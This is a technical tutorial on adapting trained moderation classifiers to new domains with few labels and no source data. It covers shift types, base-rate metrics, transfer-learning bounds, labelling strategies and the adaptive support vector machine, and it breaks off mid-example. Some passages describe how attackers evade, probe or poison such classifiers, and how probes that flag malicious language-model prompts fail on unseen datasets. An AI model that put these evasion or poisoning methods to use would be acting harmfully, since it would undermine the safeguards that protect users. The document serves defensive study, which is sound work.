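# Adapting a trained classifier with few target labels and no source data when attackers shape the new domain

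## Moving a trained classifier to a new domain with few labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or allowed and prohibited posts. Developers usually train one on labelled examples and then run it on new inputs. These inputs often come from a different distribution than the training examples, even though the developers assumed they would match. For example, a company may buy a toxicity classifier trained on forum posts and run it on video game chat, or a filter for malicious prompts may receive a style of prompt that nobody had written when its developers collected their data. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with this mismatch by adapting a classifier, or the data behind it, to the new setting.

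In a common and difficult version of the problem, the people adapting the classifier have only a handful of labelled examples from the new domain, often between one and a few dozen per category, and no access to the original training data. The problem is even harder in content moderation and misuse detection, because some of the people who produce the new data want the classifier to fail.

### Domains, scores and thresholds

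Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. Yang and Hauptmann (2008), in *A Framework for Classifier Adaptation and its Applications in Concept Detection*, define it more loosely as data of a certain type, from a certain source or from a certain period. Developers first trained the classifier on source data, which are labelled examples drawn from the source domain. The target domain is the distribution on which the classifier must now work. The source classifier is the trained classifier before adaptation, and the labelled target set is the few labelled examples from the target domain.

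Most classifiers compute a score f(x) with a decision function and flag the input if the score is at or above a threshold. When the two labels are −1 and +1, the threshold is usually zero, so the sign of the score gives the label. Adaptation can change the decision function, the threshold, or both. A new decision function can rank the inputs differently, as an adaptive support vector machine does when it adds a learned correction, the delta function, to the source classifier's scores. A new threshold changes the score at which inputs are flagged but not their ranking.

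### Three ordinary kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and the common types of shift are named after the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between the domains, but the relation between input and label, p(y | x), stays the same. An example is a harassment classifier trained on long forum posts and then moved to short game chat, provided that the same messages would count as threats in both places. Under label shift, the mix of labels, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, during a contested election the share of posts containing threats might rise fivefold, while the threats themselves read much as before.

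Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same input should now get a different label. For example, an innocent emoji may become a code for drug sales. Reviewers can produce the same effect by labelling differently, even if the posts don't change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.06–0.07%, and attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affect how reviewers label the samples.

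Real changes of domain usually mix these, but the distinction matters in practice because each takes different evidence to detect. A large set of unlabelled target inputs can show that p(x) has changed, but detecting a change in p(y | x) requires labels unless further assumptions are made. Twenty well-chosen labelled posts can be enough to reveal such a change, for example one caused by new policy or slang.

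### Measuring a classifier when harm is rare

A classifier's operating point at a given threshold consists of two rates. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

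Other measures are based on the ranking of inputs by score and need no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. Average precision is calculated by sorting inputs from highest to lowest score, computing the precision at each positive example, and averaging those values. MAP is the mean of average precision over several tasks.

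The share of inputs that are harmful strongly affects precision but does not affect AUROC. Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, and human reviewers would see roughly eleven harmless inputs for every harmful one.

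That base rate is realistic. The Instagram figure above is about one in 1,000, and Meta put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16% in the same quarter. On a test set where one input in ten is harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold would reach a precision of 91%. Label shift alone can thus fill a moderation queue mostly with false positives without changing the recall, the false-positive rate or the AUROC. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing any recall would raise precision at the lower base rate to about 47%, so small changes in that rate matter a lot when harmful inputs are rare.

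### How much a change of domain costs

Yang and Hauptmann measured how much accuracy detectors lose on television footage unlike their training data. They used 86 hours of news from six channels in the TRECVID video benchmark, cut into 61,901 shots, each labelled for 39 concepts such as "car", "sky" and "meeting". They trained one detector per concept on shots from CNN and ran all 39 on each channel. The detectors had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.319 on CNN but only 0.129 to 0.176 on the other five channels, a loss of 45 to 60%. The loss was similar for a larger change of domain, from news to documentaries. For 36 concepts, detectors trained on the whole news collection had a MAP of 0.316 on news and 0.166 on documentaries.

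Yang and Hauptmann do not state whether they kept the CNN test shots out of training, and if they did not, part of the drop is ordinary overfitting. Average precision also depends on how common a concept is (a random ranking scores roughly the share of positives), so it would fall for a concept that appears less often on another channel even if the detector ranked shots equally well. The detectors used only one frame per shot, reduced to 273 numbers describing colour and texture, which probably tied them closely to the look of one studio.

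Better features have not eliminated the drop in performance on new domains. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security vendor Zenity, Fomin (2026) tested how well activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The test used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Under standard cross-validation, which shuffles prompts from all the datasets into both training and test folds, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset entirely and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The share of malicious-benign pairs in which the benign prompt scored higher therefore rose from about 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Across four models, the gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

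The likely cause is that the probe learned a shortcut, which is to recognise the dataset a prompt came from. Several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label in those datasets. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, because a weighted gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both classes.

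Building a new classifier for every domain would avoid the loss but require much more labelling. Yang and Hauptmann estimated that labelling the TRECVID training data for 2006 alone took 1,652 hours, at one second per shot per concept. Adaptation is attractive to the extent that it gets most of the benefit of a new classifier from a small fraction of those labels.

### Working without the source data

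The simplest remedy would be to retrain on the old and new labelled data together, but this is often impossible. Li and Wu (2025), in *Asymmetric Co-Training for Source-Free Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, list privacy, storage, transmission costs, the computing needed to train on large source sets, and intellectual property among the reasons. Yang and Hauptmann gave copyright and privacy, with surveillance video as their example. In moderation, law or policy may also forbid a team to keep the worst of the material it trained a classifier on, and a team that bought its classifier from a vendor never had the data. The vendor may provide the model's weights, or only a service that returns a score for each input.

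Source-free adaptation means adapting a classifier without access to its source data. Without that data, developers can neither retrain on it nor directly measure the shift between domains. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013), in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, point out that standard adaptation methods depend on weights estimated from unlabelled samples of both domains, so the weights can't be estimated when the source samples are missing. Less obviously, the old test set is also lost, so nobody can check directly whether the adapted classifier still handles the cases it used to handle. In moderation, those cases usually still occur.

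Several neighbouring research areas deal with parts of this situation. They differ mainly in what the person doing the adaptation has in hand.

| Setting | Source data | Source classifier | Labelled target examples | Unlabelled target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain adaptation | Yes | Can be trained afresh | Few or none | Many |
| Source-free unsupervised adaptation | No | Yes | None | Many |
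| Hypothesis transfer learning | No | Yes; scores can be enough | A small set | Not required |
| Few-shot source-free adaptation | No | Yes, usually with its weights | A fixed small number per class | Not required |

Kuzborskij and Orabona describe ordinary domain adaptation and hypothesis transfer learning as maps from different inputs to a classifier. Ordinary domain adaptation takes m labelled target examples, a larger number of unlabelled target examples and a large labelled source set. Hypothesis transfer learning takes the m labelled target examples and a source hypothesis f′, a function that somebody else has already learned, and assumes nothing about how the two domains relate. Transfer succeeds if the algorithm's expected error on the target domain is no higher with f′ than without it. If the error is higher, the result is negative transfer. Their analysis uses the error of f′ on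 the target domain instead of a distance between the two distributions. This suits the source-free case because labelled target examples are enough to estimate that error, though only roughly when they are few.

Source-free unsupervised adaptation, of which SHOT is the best-known method, uses no target labels and relies instead on a large unlabelled sample. Typically, the source classifier guesses labels for the sample, and training then uses the more reliable guesses. Li and Wu note that this can fail when the unlabelled sample is too small, when it contains classes that the source classifier was not trained on, or when the class proportions have changed. Moderation teams can expect all three problems. Li and Wu instead adapt with K labelled examples from each of N classes, so a two-class problem with K = 10 needs 20 labels. This few-shot setting is separated from hypothesis transfer learning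 mostly by tradition, since Liang and colleagues count fine-tuning a neural network as a form of hypothesis transfer. Access to the weights matters more in practice, because a team that receives only the classifier's scores cannot fine-tune it.

### When attackers shape the new domain

The television channels and the held-out prompt datasets did not change in response to the classifiers under test. Fomin's datasets contain many attacks, but those attacks were not written against the probes being tested. Adversarial shift is a change in the data caused by people who want the classifier to err. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explained early on why it needs separate treatment. Nearly all learning algorithms assume that the process generating the data is independent of what the analyst does. Spam filtering breaks that assumption. The first statistical filters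 worked well until spammers learned to get past them. The filters' builders responded, and the spammers changed again. Methods for concept drift do not solve this, because they allow the data-generating process to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

Dalvi and colleagues model the situation as a game. The adversary may replace a harmful input x with an altered version A(x), and does so only if the benefit of getting past the classifier outweighs the drawbacks of the alteration. Harmless inputs stay as they are. Even this simple game violates the assumptions of both label shift and covariate shift, so guarantees that rest on either one do not carry over. Label shift assumes that each class keeps the same distribution of features, but the alterations change how the harmful class looks. Covariate shift assumes that the relationship between features and labels stays the same,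 but some harmful inputs now share their measured features with inputs that used to be safely harmless, so the right label for those features changes.

Three powers of the attacker matter for adaptation, and each matches a capability in the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. One is the power to choose the new domain, which NIST calls testing data control. This power makes evasion possible, in which the attacker changes an input so that the classifier fails to detect it. An attacker moves harmful inputs towards the kinds of input the classifier gets wrong, while natural drift moves the data without regard to the classifier's mistakes.

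Attackers may also be able to probe the classifier by submitting inputs and observing the labels or scores it returns. The game above assumes the adversary knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that kind of assumption unrealistic and showed on spam data that an attacker who starts without full knowledge can learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it. Natural drift does not depend on the classifier's outputs, but a probing attacker can use each output to choose the next input, and can probe again after the classifier is adapted.

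The attacker's remaining power is to supply examples. NIST lists this as training data control, and it leads to poisoning, which means influencing the examples or labels a classifier learns from. Moderation teams tend to look for target examples in recent posts, user reports and appeals, and attackers can write any of these. Further sampling will dilute an unrepresentative example that appears by chance under natural drift, but an attacker can keep planting more. In a target set of twenty labelled examples, each planted one makes up 5% of the data.

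## Deciding whether to adapt and which examples to label

A team whose classifier has to work on a new domain can keep it as it is, reset only its threshold, adapt its decision function, or train a new classifier. The easiest way to get evidence for this choice is to run the source classifier on the labelled target set. The team can then measure how well its scores still rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, and its true-positive and false-positive rates at the current threshold.

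### Keep, reset, adapt or replace

| What the labelled target set shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Ranking intact, both rates close to their old values | Keep the source classifier |
| Ranking intact, rates have moved | Reset the threshold |
| Ranking damaged but clearly better than chance | Adapt the decision function |
| Ranking no better than chance | Train a new classifier |

Suppose a toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on forum posts and flagged anything that scored 0.8 or more. The team labels 20 harmful and 20 harmless lines of game chat. If the AUROC on these lines is 0.94 but only 3 of the 20 harmful lines reach 0.8, the classifier still separates the two groups but gives short messages lower scores. Lowering the threshold fixes that, and choosing one number takes fewer labels than learning a new decision function. If the AUROC has fallen to 0.75, moving the threshold mostly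 trades missed threats for false alarms, so the team needs to improve the ranking. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the classifier ranks the lines about as well as chance, so its scores give a correction no useful signal. An AUROC far below 0.5 is often a sign that somebody has swapped the labels.

These readings are imprecise with so few labels. With 20 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05, and a classifier that ranks examples at random scores above 0.65 about 5% of the time. The table's middle rows are therefore easy to confuse. A team that can't tell them apart should reset the threshold first, because that doesn't change the ranking and is easy to undo.

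A classifier can also miss a new tactic even when its overall AUROC is good. If 18 of the 20 harmful lines score above every harmless line and the other 2 score below every harmless line, the AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold low enough to catch those two also flags every harmless line. The lowest-scoring harmful examples are worth reading one by one. If they have something in common, the classifier needs adapting despite the good AUROC.

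### What the source classifier's own error predicts

Yang and Hauptmann justify adaptation as a compromise between bias and variance. A classifier trained only on a few target examples is unbiased but has high variance, meaning a different handful would have produced a very different classifier. The source classifier has low variance because it learned from plenty of data, but it is biased towards the wrong domain. Adaptation makes the smallest change to the source classifier that fits the new labels reasonably well.

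Kuzborskij and Orabona worked out when this compromise is worthwhile for a simple method based on least squares. Given the source classifier f′ and m labelled target examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), they compute the residual yᵢ − f′(xᵢ), the source classifier's error on each example. They then fit a linear function to the residuals, with a penalty λ on the squared length of its weight vector, clip its output to the range from −C to C, and add it to f′. The clipped function serves as the delta function.

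Their main result concerns how well the small target set can measure the adapted classifier f. R(f) is the true risk, which here means the expected squared error on the target domain. R_loo(f) is the leave-one-out risk: train on all the examples but one, measure the squared error on the one left out, and average over all m choices. The bound is

E[(R(f) − R_loo(f))²] = O( C² · [T(R(f′)/λ) + R(f′)] / (mλ) )

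where E is the average over random draws of the target set, O(·) hides a constant factor, and T(z) is the smaller of z and C². The inputs must have length at most 1, λ must be at least 1/m, and C must be at least as large as the biggest label plus the biggest source score, both taken in absolute value.

R(f′), the source classifier's own risk on the target, is the only term that describes the relation between the two domains. For example, with labels of −1 and +1, source scores between −1 and 1, C = 2, m = 20 and λ = 0.1, the square bracket is 0.22 for a source with a risk of 0.02. It is 5 for a source with a risk of 1, which is as bad as answering 0 every time. The good source therefore makes the bound on the squared gap about 23 times smaller, and the bound on the typical gap nearly five times smaller. The team can then use the leave-one-out risk to choose settings such as λ or the kernel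 type, even with a small target set.

The fitting step can always return a zero correction, so the correction it does return must have an objective value no higher than that of a zero correction. The expected squared length of the correction's weight vector is therefore at most R(f′)/λ, which means a good source leads to a small correction. Removing one example from the target set can't change a small correction by much.

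The bound limits how misleading the measured error can be, but it does not directly limit the error itself. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2014), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, came closer to limiting the error by bounding the gap between training error and true error. Their bound also covers weighted combinations of several source classifiers. With m target labels, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m if the combination does well on the target, and in proportion to 1/√m, as in ordinary learning, if it does badly. Going from 25 labels to 100 would cut the gap to a quarter in the first case but only to a half in the second.

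Neither result applies directly to an adaptive support vector machine. The first assumes squared error and the second a smooth loss, but support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is not smooth because it has a corner. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (Aghbalou and Staerman, 2023) extends the stability analysis to losses used for training classifiers. A more serious problem for moderation is that both of Kuzborskij and Orabona's papers assume the m examples are independent random draws from the target domain. Examples from a queue of caught posts break this assumption, and so does an attacker who changes tactics after the adaptation.

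R(f′) depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Suppose every harmful input scores 0 and every harmless one scores −2. The ranking is perfect, but with labels of +1 and −1 the squared error is 1 on every input, the same as a source that always outputs 0. Adding 1 to every score reduces the risk to zero. So it makes sense to correct a uniform shift in the scores before learning anything more complicated.

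### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when using the source model does more harm than good. It happens when the source model is confidently wrong about something common in the target domain and the target labels are too few, or the penalty too strong, to correct the error.

A small calculation with the least-squares method shows this, again using the emoji that has become a code for drug sales. The source classifier gives posts with the emoji a score of −1, the correct label is now +1, and one feature responds only to these posts. Out of m = 20 labelled examples, k show the emoji, and λ is 0.1. The correction needed is 2, but the penalty shrinks it to 2k/(k + λm). With one such example, the correction is 0.67, so the adapted score is −0.33 and the classifier still misses these posts. Training without the source classifier would start from a score of 0 and reach +0.33 with the same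 example, which is enough to catch them. With three such examples, the adapted score rises to +0.2 and the adapted classifier catches them too.

The source may still be right about everything else in this example. If so, adaptation lowers the average error but makes the classifier worse on the emoji posts, and a team that checks only the average would conclude that adaptation had succeeded.

Kuzborskij and Orabona show that their method resists negative transfer in the sense that, with a useless source, it converges at the same rate as learning without one. But this result holds in the limit of many labels, so it gives little assurance when there are only twenty. The team therefore has to train a classifier on the target labels alone and compare it with the adapted one.

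That comparison can mislead if the classifier trained without transfer is poorly tuned. A prosthetic hand can recognise the movement its wearer intends from electrical signals in the arm muscles, but training it for each wearer is long and painful. Earlier studies had reported that transfer, which starts from other people's models, cut the number of training samples needed by a factor of ten. In *Adaptive Learning to Speed-Up Control of Prosthetic Hands*, Gregori, Gijsberts and Caputo (2017) repeated the experiment with 20 people with intact arms and 9 amputees, using 17 movements plus rest and between 120 and 2,160 training samples. They found the same advantage at first, but in that setup the classifier without transfer used the settings that performed best on average on other people's data. When they tuned the settings on each person's own training samples instead, it did as well as the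 two transfer methods or slightly better.

They concluded that the transfer methods relied almost entirely on the target data. The smallest training sets had fewer than seven samples per class, so plentiful labels don't explain the result. The result doesn't show that transfer is generally useless, since other people's muscle signals may be a poor source. But it does mean a reported gain from adaptation is suspect unless somebody tuned the baseline as carefully as the adaptation method.

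The earlier studies counted each overlapping 200-millisecond window of signal as a label, although a person can only produce a whole repetition of a movement, which contains many near-identical windows. Gregori and colleagues found no benefit from transfer when they counted repetitions instead. In content moderation, thirty copies of a scam message from one campaign are closer to one example than to thirty, so a team should count campaigns or accounts as well as posts. It should also keep all the posts from one campaign on the same side of any split between training and testing.

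### Choosing among several source classifiers

A team may have several candidate classifiers, such as one per language or product, or offers from different vendors. According to the theory, the best candidate is the one with the lowest risk on the target, but scoring each candidate on a tiny labelled target set is an unreliable way to find it.

Suppose one candidate classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and another catches 50% at the same false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. The team picks whichever catches more of its labelled harmful posts and tosses a coin if they tie. With one labelled harmful post, the team picks the better classifier 65% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. With ten, it picks the better one 92% of the time.

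Average precision has the same weakness. With a single positive in the sample, it equals 1 divided by that positive's rank, so a mediocre classifier that happens to rank that example first gets a perfect score.

A team can also compare candidate classifiers without labels. It might fit two Gaussian curves to each candidate's scores on unlabelled target data, hoping that a useful classifier separates harmful and harmless posts into two groups, or check how much the candidates agree with one another. Both signals are probably weak in moderation. If one post in 1,000 is harmful, a two-Gaussian fit will tend to split the harmless posts into two groups and miss the harmful ones. Agreement is informative only if the classifiers make different mistakes, and classifiers trained on similar data often miss the same tactics. If every candidate gave an evasive harmful post a low score, their agreement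 would be wrongly counted as evidence that they were accurate.

Instead of choosing one source, you can combine several. In Yang and Hauptmann's method, the adapted classifier is a weighted sum of the source classifiers plus a delta function. Training learns the weights and the delta function together, and penalises large weights so that the result doesn't rely too heavily on the sources. Kuzborskij and Orabona suggest choosing the weights by minimising the leave-one-out risk plus a similar penalty. Both methods only need the sources' scores on the target examples. But each extra source adds a weight to estimate from the same few labels, so with one or two positives per class, equal weights or a single well-understood source are probably safer.

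### Random and uncertainty-based labelling

Random selection gives every target input the same chance of being labeled. Error estimates from such a sample are unbiased, and the sample satisfies the assumption behind the bounds above. But random selection finds few harmful posts when they are rare. If one post in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing even one, and finding ten would take about 10,000 labels.

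In active learning, the team uses the classifier to help choose which examples to label. In its simplest form, uncertainty sampling, the team labels the inputs whose scores are closest to the threshold. This usually finds more harmful posts than random selection, and it concentrates the labels where a small change in the decision function changes the most classifications.

Uncertainty sampling is less reliable after a change of domain because the source classifier computes the uncertainty. Li, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-domain active learning for video concept detection*, warned that examples which look informative to a learner trained on the source may not help on the target. They proposed a model that accounts for the distributions of both domains. Saha, Rai and colleagues aligned the source and target data before acquiring any target labels. A team without the source data cannot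 use either method.

Uncertainty sampling can also miss successful attacks, because a harmful post that evades the classifier gets a low score, sometimes so low that the classifier isn't uncertain about it. The classifier may then keep missing such posts indefinitely, even after adapting to the labels that are collected.

Yang, Yan and Hauptmann (2007), in *Adapting SVM Classifiers to Data with Shifted Distributions*, proposed a selection strategy for the adaptive SVM based on minimising loss. Such strategies generally label the examples that should reduce the classifier's future errors most, so an example typical of many others can be a better choice than an unusual one near the decision boundary. The paper's main experimental claim is that the adaptive SVM beat several baselines in accuracy or efficiency on an artificial task and a video benchmark, which is little evidence of how much the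 selection strategy contributed. Any such strategy also has to estimate the reduction in loss using a classifier that may be confidently wrong.

A practical compromise is to choose posts at random but with unequal, known probabilities. A team might label one in 10 of the posts that score above 0.5 and one in 1,000 of the rest. When it estimates error rates, it counts each labelled post from the first group as 10 posts and each from the second as 1,000. This keeps the estimates unbiased and puts most of the labels where harm is more likely, while still sampling some low-scoring posts. However, the estimates have high variance, because a single harmful post from the low-scoring group counts as 1,000.

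### Selecting labels without source data

*Propensity-Driven Uncertainty Learning for Sample Exploration in Source-Free Active Domain Adaptation* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes ProULearn, a method for this setting. It selects inputs that are typical of the target domain and lie in regions where the source model's predictions are uncertain. The team labels all the selected inputs once, before training starts.

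To measure how typical an input is, ProULearn builds 200 trees that split the data at random points on random features. Isolating an outlier takes only a few splits, while isolating an input in a crowded region takes many, so the average number of splits is the typicality score. To measure uncertainty, ProULearn averages the model's predictions over the input's nearest neighbours and computes the entropy of that average, which is high when the predictions are uncertain or conflict with each other. It multiplies the two scores, picks the input with the highest product, excludes that input's neighbours to avoid near-duplicates, and repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The model then trains on the labels for the chosen inputs and its own predicted labels for the rest.

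Pan and colleagues tested ProULearn on four image benchmarks with a labeling budget of 5% of the target data. In one of the smaller tasks, this meant about 40 labels for 31 classes. ProULearn's average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points higher than that of MHPL, an earlier method for the same setting.

| Benchmark | Best method listed without target labels | MHPL, 5% labelled | ProULearn, 5% labelled |
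|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 89.9% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| Office-Home | 73.5% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| VisDA-2017 | 88.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| DomainNet-126 | 71.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |

Having labels made more difference than how carefully they were chosen. The two methods that used labels beat the best method without labels by 2.2 to 7.2 points, although their training procedures also differ. The advantage can disappear when labels are very scarce. With 1% of VisDA-2017 labelled, ProULearn reached 87.6%, slightly below the best method without labels. A method with so few labels can also fail badly on one class while the rest look fine. MHPL reached 77.7% with the same budget, and nearly two thirds of its deficit against ProULearn came from the knife class, one of twelve, where its accuracy was 20.1% against ProULearn's 95.5%.

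Some evidence suggests that typicality matters. On Office-31, selecting by the entropy of the model's predictions gave 91.3% accuracy, against 94.0% for the full method. But Pan and colleagues did not compare ProULearn with random selection, which is the comparison a team with a small labelling budget most needs. They also chose the number of neighbours by comparing benchmark accuracy across several values, which takes more labels than the stated budget. Their accuracies for two alternative clustering methods exactly match those for two alternative distance measures, so at least one of those comparisons is probably misreported.

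ProULearn needs the model's internal features, so a team that only receives scores can't use it. Labeling 5% of posts is also unrealistic for a platform with a million posts a day, since it would mean 50,000 labels. More importantly, the method avoids outliers by design, which makes sense for an image collection where every class has many members. But a new harmful tactic used by a handful of people is an outlier. ProULearn is better suited to finding a large coordinated campaign, whose similar posts form a crowded region, but only if the model's predictions for them are uncertain.

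### Why moderation labels miss undetected tactics

Most moderation teams already have labels from past decisions on posts that the classifier flagged, users reported or somebody appealed. These labels cost little, but they cover only posts that arrived by one of those routes. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues) uses the term "sample selection bias" for the general situation in which training and test data come from different distributions.

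The effect on measured performance can be large. Suppose 100,000 posts include 50 harmful ones that use tactic A and 50 that use tactic B. The classifier catches 45 of the A posts and none of the B posts, and users report two of the B posts. The team has 47 confirmed harmful posts, and the classifier caught 45 of them, so its recall appears to be 96% when it is actually 45%.

Adapting on these 47 posts would mostly teach the classifier to recognise tactic A, which it already recognises. The next round of labels would then contain even more of tactic A. User reports help only where someone who sees the post objects to it, and a drug sale in private messages, for example, may involve nobody who wants to report it.

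The usual statistical correction is to weight the labelled examples so that they resemble the whole population. Let s = 1 mean that a post received a label. The correct weight for a post x with label y is P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y), so posts that were unlikely to get a label count for more. This works if every kind of post had some chance of selection. If posts using a certain tactic had no chance, the labelled set contains none of them, and weighting can't make up for their absence. Even if the chance was small but positive, the team has to know it to compute the weight, and nobody knows the probability that a user will report a given post.

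The harmless labels have a similar bias. Many are posts that the classifier flagged and a reviewer cleared, so they resemble harmful posts far more than ordinary traffic does. A false-positive rate measured on them will be much too high, and a threshold chosen to reduce it may let through many harmful posts.

### A practical labelling mix

A better target set combines caught cases, random posts and difficult harmless posts. With 200 labels, a reasonable start is 60 caught cases, 80 random posts and 60 difficult harmless posts. This split is a judgement, and the right one depends on which errors do the most harm.

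The caught cases supply the harmful examples that random sampling can't. They should cover as many tactics and campaigns as possible, with only a few posts from each. They should also come from sources that don't depend on the classifier, such as user reports, investigators' findings and victims' complaints. Posts that the source classifier missed are the most valuable, because their large residuals help train the delta function to correct the classifier's errors. Some posts that the source classifier caught should also be kept, because without the source data they are the only protection against forgetting the old tactics during adaptation.

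Training on random traffic teaches the classifier what ordinary posts in the new domain look like. If one post in 1,000 is harmful, all 80 random posts will probably be harmless, so they are almost useless for measuring recall. The team can use them to check whether the adapted classifier has started to flag everyday language, such as a greeting or game jargon that happened to appear in several harmful examples. Because the team drew them at random, they are also the only part of the mix that can give an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate. That estimate requires keeping some of them out of training, and confirming that the rate is low takes many more than 80 posts.

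The difficult harmless cases are posts that share their topic or vocabulary with harmful ones: a news report that quotes a threat, a victim describing abuse, a player who says "I'll kill you" in a shooting game, or a security researcher discussing a malicious prompt. The classifier can learn from them which details distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. Cleared flags and successful appeals are a good source of these cases, though attackers can write appeals too. Where possible, each should come from the same channel and period as a harmful example. If all the harmful posts came from the report queue and all the harmless ones from random traffic, the classifier could learn to recognise the queue, just as Fomin's probes appear to have learned to recognise datasets.

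Harmful posts make up 30% of the mix (60 of 200) but only 0.1% of real traffic, so a classifier trained on the mix will tend to give scores that are too high for deployment. The team therefore has to set the threshold again after adapting, using data that reflects the real base rate. If the team can get more labels later, a good use for them is to label a random sample of posts that score well below the threshold, where an undetected tactic would be.

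## Shifting the decision boundary with an adaptive support vector machine

The adaptive support vector machine learns a delta function from the labelled target set and adds it to the source classifier's scores. It differs from an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) in only one respect, so this section explains the ordinary SVM first.

### The ordinary support vector machine

A linear SVM scores an input x as w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. The inputs that score zero form its decision boundary. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples on either side. It requires every harmful example (label +1) to score at least 1 and every harmless one (label −1) to score −1 or less. It then makes w as short as possible, because the distance between a score of 0 and a score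 of 1 is 1/‖w‖. Real data rarely allow perfect separation, so each example i may fall short by an amount ξ_i, with a penalty of C per unit. Only the examples on the margin or short of it, called support vectors, affect the boundary.

To get a curved boundary, the SVM replaces x with a longer list of features φ(x). Training and scoring use only the inner products φ(x)·φ(z). A formula called the kernel, K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), gives these without computing the features themselves.

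### Learning only the correction

In the version that Yang and Hauptmann describe, the adapted classifier is

f(x) = f_s(x) + w·φ(x)

where f_s is the source classifier's decision function and w·φ(x) is the delta function. Training solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i
subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the labelled target examples. This looks like the ordinary problem, but w now describes only the correction. The length of w therefore measures how far the adapted classifier has moved from the source classifier. If the source classifier already scores every labelled example on the correct side by at least 1, the best w is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise training looks for the smallest correction that fixes the errors, and C decides how hard it tries.

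The usual way to solve the problem is to attach a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 to each margin constraint and another, μ_i ≥ 0, to each condition ξ_i ≥ 0. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σ α_i y_i φ(x_i). Doing the same for ξ_i gives α_i = C − μ_i, so no α_i can exceed C. Substituting these results back leaves a problem in the α_i alone, known as the dual:

maximise Σ (1 − y_i f_s(x_i)) α_i − ½ Σ Σ α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)
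subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C

The adapted classifier is then

f(x) = f_s(x) + Σ α_i y_i K(x, x_i)

In an ordinary SVM, the factor multiplying each α_i in the first sum is 1. Here it is 1 − y_i f_s(x_i), the amount by which the source classifier falls short of the required margin on that example. A harmful post that the source classifier scores at −2 has a factor of 3, so the objective rises quickly as its α grows. The factor is 0.5 for a harmful post scored at +0.5 and −2 for one scored at +3. The post at +3 gets no weight unless the corrections for other examples would push its score below 1. Most of the weight therefore goes to examples that the source classifier gets wrong.

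### Using the source classifier as a black box

The source classifier enters the dual only through its scores on the labelled target examples, so the team doesn't need its weights, gradients or training data. The classifier may be a decision tree or a vendor's online service. The delta function can also use different features from the source classifier. For example, a team could correct a vendor's text score with a delta function based on account age.

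The team does need a numerical score on a suitable scale. Suppose the vendor returns a probability of toxicity and flags posts at 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 puts the threshold at zero, but the scores then range from −0.8 to 0.2, so no harmful post can reach the required score of 1. Training would push up the scores even of harmful posts that the vendor already catches. Converting the probabilities and the threshold to log-odds before subtracting avoids this. A harmful post with a probability of 0.95 then scores about 1.6 and needs no correction.

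The adapted classifier also calls the source classifier on every new input. The delta function is useless on its own if the vendor withdraws the service, and it may no longer fit the source classifier's errors if the vendor updates the model.

### A worked example with two posts

Suppose each post is a vector (1, x1, x2), where x1 counts known abusive terms and x2 counts uses of a new coded term. The source classifier is f_s = 2x1 − 1, which flags any post with at least one known term and ignores the coded term. The two labelled target posts are (1, 0, 1), which is abusive and contains the coded term, and (1, 0, 0), which is harmless and contains neither kind of term. The delta function is linear, so K is the ordinary inner product.

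The source classifier gives both posts a score of −1. For the abusive post, 1 − y f_s is 2. For the harmless post it is 0, because the source classifier already scores it exactly at the margin. The kernel values are 2 for the abusive post with itself, 1 for the harmless post with itself, and 1 between the two. Writing α₁ for the abusive post and α₂ for the harmless one, the dual objective is

2α₁ − α₁² + α₁α₂ − ½α₂²

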